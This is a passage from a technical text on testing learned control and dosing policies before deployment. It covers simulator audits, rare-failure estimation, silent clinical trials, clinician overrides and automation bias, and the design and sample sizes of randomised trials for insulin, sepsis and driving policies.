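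Running a trusted policy inside the simulator was the best quick check that Singh found. The check's ranking of the released network and its 18 adjusted copies had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking by how well their policies walked, where 1 is a perfect match. Ranking them by prediction error one and eight steps ahead put them partly in reverse order. But the check may only measure how far each copy had moved from the original network, and a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy to run.

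The ranking also depends on the performance measure. On Singh's first measure, policies from two badly damaged simulators came third and fourth out of nine because they stood still and never fell. Singh replaced it with a measure on which standing still earns almost nothing. The audit is limited to one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh did not run any tests on hardware.

### Counting runs without a failure

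Once a team has a simulator it trusts for the purpose, it has to decide how many runs are enough. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 test runs without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

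The runs have to be independent. If failure depends mainly on the patient, 300 nights without a failure from ten virtual patients count as only ten cases, and the policy could still fail for as many as 26% of patients. A team that repairs a policy after a failure also has to start counting again with new runs, because passing the runs that guided the repair is only weak evidence that the policy is safe.

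The bound also applies only to the conditions the team simulated. In the earlier insulin example, the low dose carried a 0.5% risk of hypoglycaemia on ordinary evenings and an 8% risk after a bicycle ride. In a simulator without exercise, there is a 22% chance of seeing no hypoglycaemia in 300 evenings. If the team saw none, it would report a risk below 1%, but with a ride on one evening in ten, the real risk is 1.25%.

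### Finding rare failures faster

Random simulator runs are a slow way to study rare failures. Suppose an insulin pump's glucose sensor suddenly reads far too high on one night in 1,000, and the policy then causes severe hypoglycaemia one time in ten. This failure occurs on one night in 10,000, so measuring its rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, or a million simulated nights.

Rare-event sampling makes the dangerous condition common and then corrects for having done so. If the simulator produces the sensor fault on half of all nights, 2,000 nights will include about 1,000 faults and 100 failures. Faults are now 500 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ of a failure. The estimated rate is

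$$\frac{100 \times 0.002}{2000} = 0.0001,$$

which is correct, and it took 500 times fewer runs. This is the same reweighting that off-policy evaluation uses, except that here the engineers know both sets of probabilities because they chose them. They still have to get the real frequency of the fault from somewhere. If it is one night in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

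When engineers don't know which condition to make more common, they can estimate the risk of a failure in stages, a method called splitting. To estimate how often glucose falls below 54 mg/dL overnight, they simulate 1,000 nights and save the simulator's state in each one where glucose falls below 80. They start 1,000 new runs from those states, save the state in each run that falls below 65, and restart from there to count how many fall below 54. If a tenth of the runs cross the threshold at each stage, the estimated risk is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 1,000. Splitting works poorly for sudden failures, such as a pump delivering its whole reservoir at once.

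Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a fixed policy fail. Its designers first used it to find near-collisions in simulations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A second learning algorithm controls the disturbances $x_t$, such as meals, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles, and tries to solve

$$\max_{x_1,\ldots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure.}$$

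At each step, the algorithm gets a higher reward for a more probable disturbance. If the run ends safely, it gets a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, such as how far the lowest glucose reading was above 54 mg/dL. The penalty lets the algorithm improve before it has found any failure.

Suppose an insulin policy fails either after a sensor fault, which has a probability of 0.1%, or when the wearer goes cycling (10%) and independently overestimates the carbohydrate in her dinner (5%). The combination has a probability of 0.5%, so a search for the most likely failure will return it, whereas a team testing only single faults would have found only the sensor fault.

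Searching for failures in a simulator produces examples of failure but doesn't estimate how often failures occur. If the search finds none, it may only have been too weak. It also tends to find the same failure repeatedly, so engineers have to exclude the ones they already know about. The search can use only disturbances that the simulator can produce.

### Measuring the gap with paired runs

To find out how far a simulator differs from reality, a team can run the same policy under matched conditions in both. For each pair $i$, it subtracts the simulated result from the real one:

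$$d_i = m_i^{\text{real}} - m_i^{\text{sim}}.$$

Averaging the differences between matched real and simulated tests gives an estimate of the gap. Suppose engineers measure a car's stopping distance in 25 tests at different speeds and simulate each test. The distances have a standard deviation of 10 metres, mostly because of speed. The real car needs an average of 1.5 metres more to stop than the simulated one, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The 95% interval for the gap is 1.1 to 1.9 metres. If the engineers had compared two unmatched sets of 25 tests, the interval would have been about −4 to 7 metres, and they could not have told whether there was a gap.

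Singh's audit includes a robotics example, with two simulators in place of a simulator and a real robot. The released recording came from one physics simulator, and Singh had built another. Singh replayed the recorded joint commands in the new simulator and compared the motion. After half a second, the error was 0.23, far better than the 0.64 from assuming that the robot stayed as it was. After two seconds, it was 1.04, worse than the 0.69 from that assumption. But when the developers' policy controlled the robot itself, the two simulators agreed well:

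| Measure | Recording | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in following the commanded speed | 0.072 m/s | 0.069 m/s |
| Share of time with two feet on the ground | 84% | 79% |

When recorded commands are replayed in a simulator, errors build up because the commands can't respond to a small slip, whereas a policy detects the slip and corrects it. A team should both replay commands and run the policy, because replay helps to locate errors in the simulated physics, while running the policy shows whether those errors affect its performance. Good agreement between the simulator and the robot under one policy is weak evidence of agreement under another that moves the robot differently.

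Timing errors can create a false gap between a simulator and the physical system. The released evaluation code for the Robotic World Model fed each joint command to the network one step (a fiftieth of a second) late. Singh found that this alone raised the one-step prediction error by 55%. Engineers should check that the simulator and robot logs are aligned in time before attributing a gap to friction or motors.

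In medicine, *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* used a randomised trial of two kinds of automated insulin delivery to make a paired comparison between simulated and real patients. The researchers built a virtual copy of each participant from data on one kind of delivery, simulated the other kind and compared the result with what happened in the trial. This is a harder test than reproducing the data used to build the copy, because the simulation must predict the effect of a change in treatment.

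| Time in range | Simulated | Observed | Interval for observed minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer announces meals | 84.9% | 84.3% | −4.0 to 2.8 points |
| Fully automatic | 76.6% | 77.4% | −2.5 to 4.2 points |

The researchers used equivalence tests, which require the data to show that any difference is too small to matter clinically. Time in range passed, but time below range did not. Failing the test doesn't prove that the simulator was wrong about low glucose, and an index of low-glucose risk did pass. Still, the trial could not confirm the simulator's predictions of time below range, which is one of the most important measures for safety.

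### Physical tests in stages

Physical tests include factors that nobody thought to simulate, which makes them useful but can also make them dangerous. Engineers therefore give the policy more freedom in stages. They might first hang a legged robot from a frame, with its feet off the ground, and check its joint limits, command timing and emergency stop. They then let it walk slowly in a harness on a flat floor. After that they add a payload, a slope and a wet surface, one at a time and then together, before removing the harness in a fenced area.

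For a car, the sequence could start with the real control computer connected to simulated sensors, continue on a closed track with dummy pedestrians, and then move to public roads with a trained driver, in a limited area and in good weather. Before each stage, the team should decide how many runs it needs, how many failures it will accept and which results will send the policy back to an earlier stage. It should also write down the simulator's predictions. If the car needs 1.5 metres more than predicted to stop on a dry track, the team should find out why before testing it on a wet one.

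Test results can miss failures that a human supervisor prevented. For example, if a safety driver brakes before the car reaches a cyclist, the log will contain no collision. The team can simulate what would have happened without the driver, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts the behaviour of the car and the cyclist. Counting every intervention as a possible failure is safer, but it makes a policy look worse if the safety driver is quick to intervene.

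Measuring rare harms on public roads takes a long time. In the United States, a little more than one person dies in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car causes less than one death per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need almost 14 years to drive that far. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take nearly 10 billion miles. By then the developers would have changed the software many times, and miles driven before each change may no longer count.

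Developers can count more frequent events instead of deaths, such as minor collisions or hard braking. This gives an answer sooner but assumes that these events are related to deaths in the same way for the new policy as for human drivers. A policy that brakes gently and often might have few near-misses but still fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

Tests of specific situations are faster. The overall failure rate is the sum over conditions $c$ of how often each occurs and how often the policy fails in it:

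$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(\text{failure} \mid c).$$

Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 100,000 miles. If the policy hits the child in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases, these collisions happen less than once per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the policy meets this 1 in 1,000 limit takes 3,000 test runs without a collision, most of them in a simulator that has been checked against paired track tests. Showing the same collision rate per mile through road driving alone would take 300 million miles without such a collision.

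The sum is only as complete as the list of conditions. Road miles help extend the list and show how incomplete it is. If a fleet logs 10,000 unusual situations and 200 of them are of a type that occurred only once, then about 2% of the next unusual situations will be of a type the team has never seen. This calculation, called the Good-Turing estimate, assumes that future driving resembles past driving. A fleet that has driven only in Arizona can't use it to predict how often new types of situations will occur in a Norwegian winter.

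## Running the policy in clinics before it decides treatment

A hospital can first test a dosing policy in a silent trial, also called shadow mode, where the policy runs on live cases but clinicians don't see its output. If the results are good, clinicians see the recommendations in the next stage and decide whether to follow them.

### How a silent trial works

1. Freeze the policy, the code that prepares its inputs and any thresholds. A later change to any of them starts a new trial.
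2. Write down which patients are eligible, which outcomes and subgroups the team will examine, and what results it expects.
3. Run the policy on the live data. At each decision, save the inputs as they stood at that moment, the recommended dose and the forecast, with a time stamp.
4. Keep the output from everyone who treats the patients. Decide beforehand what the researchers will do if it warns of a danger nobody has noticed, because alerting the ward ends the silence for that patient.
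5. When the outcomes arrive, compare the inputs with the training data, the forecasts with the outcomes, and the recommended doses with the doses clinicians gave.

Saving predictions before the outcomes exist is called prediction registration, and it stops a team from later picking the threshold that happens to fit best. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model predicted the length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions over six months, and the researchers kept the stored predictions hidden from clinicians. A dosing policy needs an extra step, because its forecast depends on a dose that the clinician hasn't chosen yet. The team can save a forecast for every available dose (25 combinations for the AI Clinician) and later use the one for the dose the patient received.

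Teams have to work out most of the details of a silent trial themselves. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist and that some of these trials used measures with no clinical value. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduced CANAIRI, an international project that is drafting guidance.

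### What a silent trial can reveal

Live data arrive late and incomplete. The AI Clinician, for example, would often have to recommend a dose before receiving the laboratory results it was trained to use. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, adds that silent running can reveal when a patient group has been defined by later events. The AI Clinician's developers excluded some dying patients this way, but a live system can't identify those patients in advance.

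*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed example from a children's hospital in Toronto, where a model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. The model's score was how often it ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, so guessing would score 0.50. It scored 0.90 on held-out images from the original data, but in the silent trial it scored 0.50 and flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

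The team found that the new patients were younger and that more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Both differences were statistically significant, but adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. Most of the problem was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to 0.84 without age and side and 0.85 with them.

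Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new data, where it scored 0.91 to 0.92 but still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. They reported that it caught at least 95% of obstructed kidneys in every subgroup that had any, and took this as support for its safety. But the trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. Catching all six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, even if the six cases are independent.

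### Scoring the gap by subgroup

For a dosing policy, the team can measure part of the deployment gap at this stage by comparing forecasts with outcomes under the doses that patients actually took. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ cases,

$$\text{gap}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} (y_i - \hat{p}_i),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if not, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the registered forecast of its probability.

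The earlier insulin model, which left out exercise, predicted a 3% daily risk of hypoglycaemia for everyone. Suppose a team runs the policy silently for 2,000 days and asks wearers to keep an exercise diary, which is not an input to the policy. The last column gives the share of days when the policy's dose was close to the wearer's own.

| Group | Days | Predicted | Observed | Gap in points (95% interval) | Similar dose |
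|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 3% | 3% | 0 (−0.7 to 0.7) | 74% |
| Under 65 | 1,200 | 3% | 3% | 0 (−1.0 to 1.0) | 74% |
| 65 and over | 800 | 3% | 3% | 0 (−1.2 to 1.2) | 74% |
| Rest days | 1,600 | 3% | 1% | −2 (−2.5 to −1.5) | 85% |
| Exercise days | 400 | 3% | 11% | +8 (4.9 to 11.1) | 30% |

The forecast looks perfect overall and in both age groups, and the error is visible only in the diary. A silent trial is therefore a good time to collect information that the routine record lacks. The intervals were calculated as if days were independent.

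The last column shows that the policy would have given a noticeably different dose on 280 of the 400 exercise days. Its dose was usually larger, because wearers cut their insulin before exercise and the policy didn't account for exercise. The 11% risk was observed with the wearers' smaller doses. The risk with the policy's doses would probably be higher, but the trial can't measure it because nobody took those doses. *AI as an intervention* recommends using off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials. This gives an estimate for the untried doses, but hidden confounding could still bias it.

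A silent policy's recommendations also don't affect the glucose readings it receives later. If it recommends too much insulin at 8 p.m. and the wearer takes less, its 10 p.m. recommendation is based on a normal reading, not the low one its own dose could have caused. A silent trial therefore tests single decisions in situations that result from people's dosing choices, and provides little evidence of how the policy would perform if it controlled insulin for a whole night.

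### When clinicians can refuse

In the next stage, the clinician sees the recommendation and decides what to give. She may refuse it because she knows something that isn't in the policy's inputs, such as a planned operation or a patient's wish to stop treatment. She may also refuse out of habit, for lack of time or because she has a different goal, so the team should ask for her reason when she decides.

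A button that records only whether the clinician accepted the advice loses much of this information. Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians often followed part of a sepsis recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest, which they call negotiation. A useful log therefore records the dose given, the time it was given, and the clinician's own choice before seeing the advice.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a statistical test of whether clinicians' judgements contain information about the outcome that no algorithm could get from the recorded inputs. Suppose 500 patients have nearly identical records and a predicted 10% risk of deteriorating. Before seeing any advice, their doctors say they are worried about 100 of them. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the record, about 10 of those 100 would deteriorate. If 25 do, along with 25 of the other 400, the model's average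 prediction is right but the doctors have information that the model lacks. The test can miss such information if worried doctors treat patients earlier and prevent the deterioration.

The paper applies its test to emergency physicians assessing patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. It argues for keeping experts involved even when an algorithm predicts much better than they do.

Automation bias is the opposite risk. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor et al., 2024) defines it as a tendency to disregard, or not look for, contradictory information once a person has accepted a computer's answer as correct. It makes a low refusal rate hard to interpret, because clinicians may be accepting recommendations they haven't checked. Deliberately giving clinicians dangerous recommendations would put real patients at risk, so researchers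 test for this with simulated patients.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) built a ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each of 38 intensive care physicians saw six patients with sepsis. The physicians examined each patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the system's advice and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the advised doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

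The researchers had written all the advice themselves. Each physician received safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two, where the recommended doses were far too high or too low. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the study's abstract also counts physicians who didn't stop the advice and only asked for a second opinion. These requests were already common before physicians saw any advice (40%), compared with 57% after unsafe advice. A senior colleague would probably have caught some of the remaining errors, but senior physicians in the study also failed to stop some.

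If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians refused recommendations at the same rates as in the simulation, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones. Only 13% of the refusals would be of unsafe recommendations, and about eight unsafe doses would go through. A team that wants to find missing factors has to read the reasons for refusals, because it can learn little from the number of refusals.

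Bad advice can also affect a dose without the physician accepting it in full. The study measured its influence as

$$\frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{first dose}},$$

so a physician who moves a fifth of the way towards the advice scores 0.2. The score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues describe unsafe advice as less influential, and fluid doses did shift less after it (40 against 80 ml an hour). But vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe advice was so much further from what physicians had first chosen.

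The nurse also tried to persuade each physician to change their decision on one of the unsafe recommendations. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, then accepted a recommendation they had planned to stop.

Explanations are a common proposal for helping people notice bad advice. The system's screen showed four kinds, including the patient measurements that supposedly mattered most. Nagendran and colleagues found that the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations against 704), but almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect of the explanations. But an explanation built from a model's inputs can't include a factor missing from them, so even a well-studied explanation might not help with the omissions that matter here.

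The simulation probably overstates how well physicians would protect patients from an incomplete model. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians were under no time pressure, and the chart and handover note contained the information needed to recognise the danger. A dose that is 30% too high because of a factor nobody at the bedside knows about would be much harder to catch.

### The AI Clinician at the bedside

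The AI Clinician's developers planned two studies in working intensive care units. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, known as XP1, was designed to check that the software works reliably on live hospital data. Off-duty clinicians reviewed its output on batches of patient data with names removed, so the output could not affect care.

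Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* moves the system to bedside computers in four units across two NHS trusts. Senior intensive care doctors are to evaluate it on adults in the first 24 hours of sepsis. The study is planned for 64 participants and is meant to test whether the system can run in practice, before a randomised trial tests whether it improves outcomes.

XP2's entry rules address one omission in the original training data by excluding patients who are not meant to receive full active treatment or whom doctors expect to die within a day. Doctors can judge this when a patient enters the study, whereas the original developers had to guess it afterwards from the records. XP2 includes no nurses, but the investigators say they will study nurses later.

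The bedside study of the AI Clinician has no published results. One copy of its registry entry still lists the study as not yet enrolling. A second copy of the entry from Imperial College London, last updated on 28 February 2023, lists the status as unknown and the planned completion date as 30 June 2023. Neither copy shows any findings, but the entry is outdated, so the study may have run.

### An insulin policy tested in stages

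In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed and tested a policy called RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai, then tried it on patients. The policy recommends insulin injections for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes. The researchers first trained a model of how patients' glucose changes. They then trained the policy inside that model and also rewarded it for staying close to what doctors had prescribed. On held-out patients, the model's glucose forecasts were wrong by 38 mg/dL on average.

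| Stage | Cases | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases from a hospital that supplied training data | 40 patients, 226 doses | 15 physicians, scored against doses chosen by three specialists | Average error of 1.18 units; 1.46 for junior, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior physicians |
| Past cases from another hospital | 40 cases | The treating physicians' plans, reviewed blind by specialists | Specialists preferred the policy's plan in 64% of cases, and in 66% on a repeat review |
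| Live use with a doctor's approval | 20 patients, 40 plans | None | Doctors found about 70% of plans acceptable at first, and adopted 77.5% at a repeat review |
| Feasibility trial | 16 patients, up to five days each | None | Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL |

The first two stages measured agreement with specialists, not patient outcomes. The specialists who set the reference doses came from Zhongshan Hospital, which also supplied training data, so the policy may have scored well partly because it had learned their habits. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise in adoption during the third stage as growing trust, but automation bias could also have caused it.

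In the feasibility trial, doctors confirmed the doses twice a day and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The share of time that patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last 24. The share of time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, going from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the trial defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help.

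The results are encouraging, but the trial had no control group, so it can't show how much the policy contributed. The patients had come into hospital because their glucose was poorly controlled. They ate standard hospital meals, and their doctors would have adjusted their insulin anyway. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that clinicians working without the policy would lower average glucose by 45 mg/dL, which is also how much it fell in the trial. The policy may have matched good routine care, which would still be useful if it saved doctors time, but nothing in the trial suggests that it did better.

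Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. With no severe episodes among them, the 95% upper limit on the share of patients who would have one is about 17%. The doctors replaced roughly one recommendation in ten, so the results reflect the policy combined with their corrections. The trial scheduled no physical activity, one of the factors most likely to make an insulin policy fail at home. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that use outside hospital would have to account for exercise and varied meals.

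### What early studies should report

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for this stage, when a system first advises clinicians on real patients. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups took part in agreeing on the guideline, which focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones.

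It asks researchers to state which patients and users the system is for, what current practice is and where the system's advice enters the care pathway. It also asks them to describe the system's version, its inputs and how it handles missing data, and to report any changes made during the study. The results should cover errors and harms, how easily people learned to use the system, how often they followed its advice and why they departed from it.

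Doctors' reasons for rejecting recommendations matter most for finding unmodelled factors. Wang and colleagues report the adoption rate in their main text but don't explain there why doctors rejected the other 9.8% of recommendations. Doctors may have rejected some of them because of a factor missing from the policy's inputs. If they had recorded a short reason for each rejection, the developers would have had a list of factors to check before a larger trial.

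## Randomised trials of learned policies

After these early studies, a larger trial that randomises which patients or hospitals use a policy can measure the effect of the policy itself.

### How chance balances unrecorded factors

In the infection example, the drug looked harmful because clinicians gave it mostly to severely ill patients. If a coin toss decides instead, about half of the severely ill patients get the drug, even though nobody has recorded severity. The coin toss also splits patients about evenly on every other factor present at the start, including those nobody has thought of.

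Randomisation can still leave the groups slightly unbalanced. With 1,000 patients in each group, the share of severe patients could easily differ by 4 percentage points. Severity adds 40 points to the risk of death, so this imbalance could shift the difference in death rates by 1.6 points. The confidence interval accounts for such chance differences, and unlike bias from confounding, they shrink as the trial grows.

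A randomised trial also measures whether using a model helps patients, which accurate forecasts cannot show. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts short survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors might withhold radiotherapy from these patients, although fast-growing tumours respond better to it. The patients would die sooner, and the model would still look accurate because it had predicted short survival.

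Randomisation does not make up for conditions that are absent from the trial. If no patient exercises during a hospital trial of an insulin-dosing policy, the groups are balanced for exercise, but the trial can't show what the policy does to someone who goes cycling. Results may also differ in other hospitals, where staff respond differently to advice, or in later years, when treatments have changed. A trial can also easily miss rare harms. If a policy causes a fatal error in one patient in 1,000, there is a 29% chance that no such error will occur among 1,250 treated patients.

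### Five ways to randomise

| Design | What chance decides | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-level | Whether a patient's clinicians see the policy's advice | Does the advice help patients like these? | Clinicians may apply what they learn from the advice to the control group |
| Cluster-crossover | In which periods each hospital uses the policy | What happens when a hospital adopts the policy? | Habits may carry over from one period to the next |
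| Stepped-wedge | When each hospital starts using the policy permanently | What happens as the policy spreads to every hospital? | Outcomes may be changing over time for other reasons |
| Sequential multiple-assignment | A patient's treatment at each of several decision points | Which sequence of treatments works best, and for whom? | Few patients follow any one sequence |
| Micro-randomised | Whether to intervene at each of many moments in a person's daily life | Does intervening now help over the next few hours, and in what circumstances? | It can't measure effects on slow outcomes such as survival |

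Patient-level, cluster-crossover and stepped-wedge trials usually test a finished policy, whereas sequential and micro-randomised trials mostly supply data for building one. The college drinking study used earlier to illustrate Q-learning was a sequential trial, because the investigators randomised the heavy drinkers a second time.

A micro-randomised trial could help with the exercise problem. Each evening, an insulin app would randomly either remind the wearer to plan for exercise or send no reminder. With 100 wearers over 90 days, the trial would have 9,000 randomised evenings. The researchers could see whether reminders prevent low glucose, and for which wearers. They would have to account for similarities between evenings from the same person.

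van Amsterdam and colleagues call the cluster-randomised trial the ultimate test of a new treatment policy, because it includes the way clinicians respond to the advice. But clinicians in such a trial still choose each patient's treatment, so hidden confounding can still affect any comparison between doses. Checking the policy's forecast for a particular dose works best with data from a trial that randomised the dose itself.

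Analysts can also use data of that kind to evaluate a policy that nobody has followed. They average the outcomes of patients whose random treatment matched the policy's choice. Chance determined who matched, so unmeasured differences in illness severity can't bias the result. But the estimate applies only if clinicians would always follow the policy.

### Policies that keep learning

Some policies keep changing during the trial. REINFORCE, a digital-health trial by Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), used reinforcement learning to personalise messages that encourage people to take their medication. Such a system tries different messages, records whether people take their pills and favours the messages that seem to work.

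Randomising people to receive either the learning system or no messages fairly tests the whole learning process, but not the final policy, which few participants will have used for long. If all participants share one policy, each person's behaviour affects the messages that later participants get, so the analysis can't treat participants as independent.

Comparing individual messages is harder, because the system changes how often it sends each one. Suppose people take their pills on 80% of days in summer and 60% in winter, whichever of two messages they get. The system sends message A on half of the summer days and, after a lucky run, on 90% of the winter days. If the two seasons are equally long, the average for message A is

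$$\frac{0.5 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 60\%}{0.5 + 0.9} = 67\%,$$

while the average for message B is 77%. Message B looks ten points better only because the system sent it mostly in summer.

The researchers can correct this because they know the probability of each message on each day. Weighting each day by the inverse of the probability of the message sent gives 70% for both messages. The system should log its probabilities and keep each one above a minimum, such as 10%, so that no day gets a weight above ten.

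For drug doses, it is safer to freeze the policy between updates. An independent board can review each new version before patients receive it, and the analysis should record which version each patient got.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a team expects its policy to reduce deaths from 30% to 25% and wants an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, known as 80% power. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the number of patients in each group is

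$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the death rates under usual care and under the policy. This gives about 1,250 patients per group.

Randomising whole hospitals takes more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The intracluster correlation, $\rho$, measures this similarity as the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. With $m$ patients per cluster, the required number grows by a factor of

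$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With clusters of 50 patients and a correlation of 0.02, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1.98, so the trial needs about 2,470 patients per group, or 50 hospitals in each. In *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) assumed a correlation of 0.003 for their sepsis trial. At that value, clusters of 50 add only about 15% to the sample size. A crossover design can reduce the number of patients further because each hospital serves as its own control.

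Agreement between the policy and the clinicians can matter even more than clustering, because the policy can help only patients whose treatment it changes. Suppose it recommends the usual treatment for half the patients, and clinicians accept its advice for 80% of the others. Its advice then changes treatment for 40% of patients, so a benefit of five percentage points among them becomes two points overall. Detecting a fall from 30% to 28% takes about 8,100 patients per group.

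Peltan and colleagues allowed for this in their plan by assuming that the treatment would not affect patients on the lowest drug doses, who made up about 30% of the expected total. To reduce overall mortality by 5.4 percentage points, the treatment would therefore have to reduce it by about 7.7 points among the other patients.

### Making the deployment gap an outcome

A trial can also measure how wrong the policy's predicted benefit was. Before the first patient enters, the team registers the predicted death rate under usual care and under the policy, with an interval for the difference. The gap is the predicted benefit minus the observed benefit. In this invented example, 1,250 patients are in each group:

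| | Deaths under usual care | Deaths under the policy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| Observed | 33% | 30% | 3 points |

The predicted benefit is five points larger than the observed benefit. If the prediction has a standard error of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about 0.3 to 9.7, which excludes zero. The interval for the observed benefit runs from −0.6 to 6.6, which includes zero. The trial therefore shows that the prediction was too optimistic, but not that the policy saves lives.

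Mortality under the policy was eight percentage points higher than predicted. Mortality in the control group, which received usual care, was also three points higher than predicted, probably because the patients were sicker than expected. Only the other five points reflect an error in the predicted benefit, and a study without a control group could not have separated them from the three.

The prediction also has to match how clinicians will use the policy. If it assumes they always follow the advice, but they follow it only half the time, the gap between predicted and observed results will include the effect of their refusals. The team can register one prediction for full use and another for the expected level of use. It should also run the policy on the control group, without showing clinicians the advice, to find out how often that advice would have changed treatment.

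### Stopping rules and suspected omissions

Repeatedly checking a trial's results for a benefit increases the risk of a false positive. If a team checks five times and stops as soon as the $p$-value falls below 0.05, the risk is about 14%, not 5%. Peltan and colleagues planned a single early check for benefit, using the Haybittle-Peto rule, which stops a trial only if the difference is very large, typically about three standard errors. An independent board also reviewed safety every six months.

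Stopping a trial for harm should usually take less evidence than stopping it for benefit. Suppose doctors expect 1% of patients to have severe hypoglycaemia during a trial of an insulin policy. If the true risk is 1%, a rule that pauses the trial when four of the first 100 patients have an episode would cause a false alarm in 2% of trials. If the policy raised the risk to 5%, the rule would pause the trial 74% of the time. The team should also pause the trial if the policy stops receiving one of its inputs or someone changes the software.

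Harm to a small group can disappear in the overall result. Suppose 20% of the wearers in an insulin trial exercise regularly, and the policy doesn't take exercise into account:

| | Days with hypoglycaemia, usual care | Days with hypoglycaemia, policy |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exercisers | 6% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 2% | 1% |
| All wearers | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The trial would find no difference overall. To detect the problem, the team has to ask participants about exercise at the start, even though the policy doesn't use the answer. The team can then randomise exercisers and non-exercisers separately, a step called stratification, and plan in advance to compare the policy's effect in the two groups.

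Detecting a difference between the policy's effects in two equally large subgroups takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The team should therefore limit subgroup comparisons to the few omitted factors that worry it most.

### An insulin system compared with senior physicians

Ying and colleagues tested an insulin dosing system in a randomised trial of 149 people with type 2 diabetes on endocrinology wards at three medical centres (*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, 2025). For five days, either the system or senior physicians set each patient's insulin doses.

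Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the physicians. The estimated difference was 2.7 points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The criterion for noninferiority, set in advance, was that the system be at most 6 points worse, or about 86 minutes a day. The interval excludes a loss that large, so the system met this criterion. The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that the system was better.

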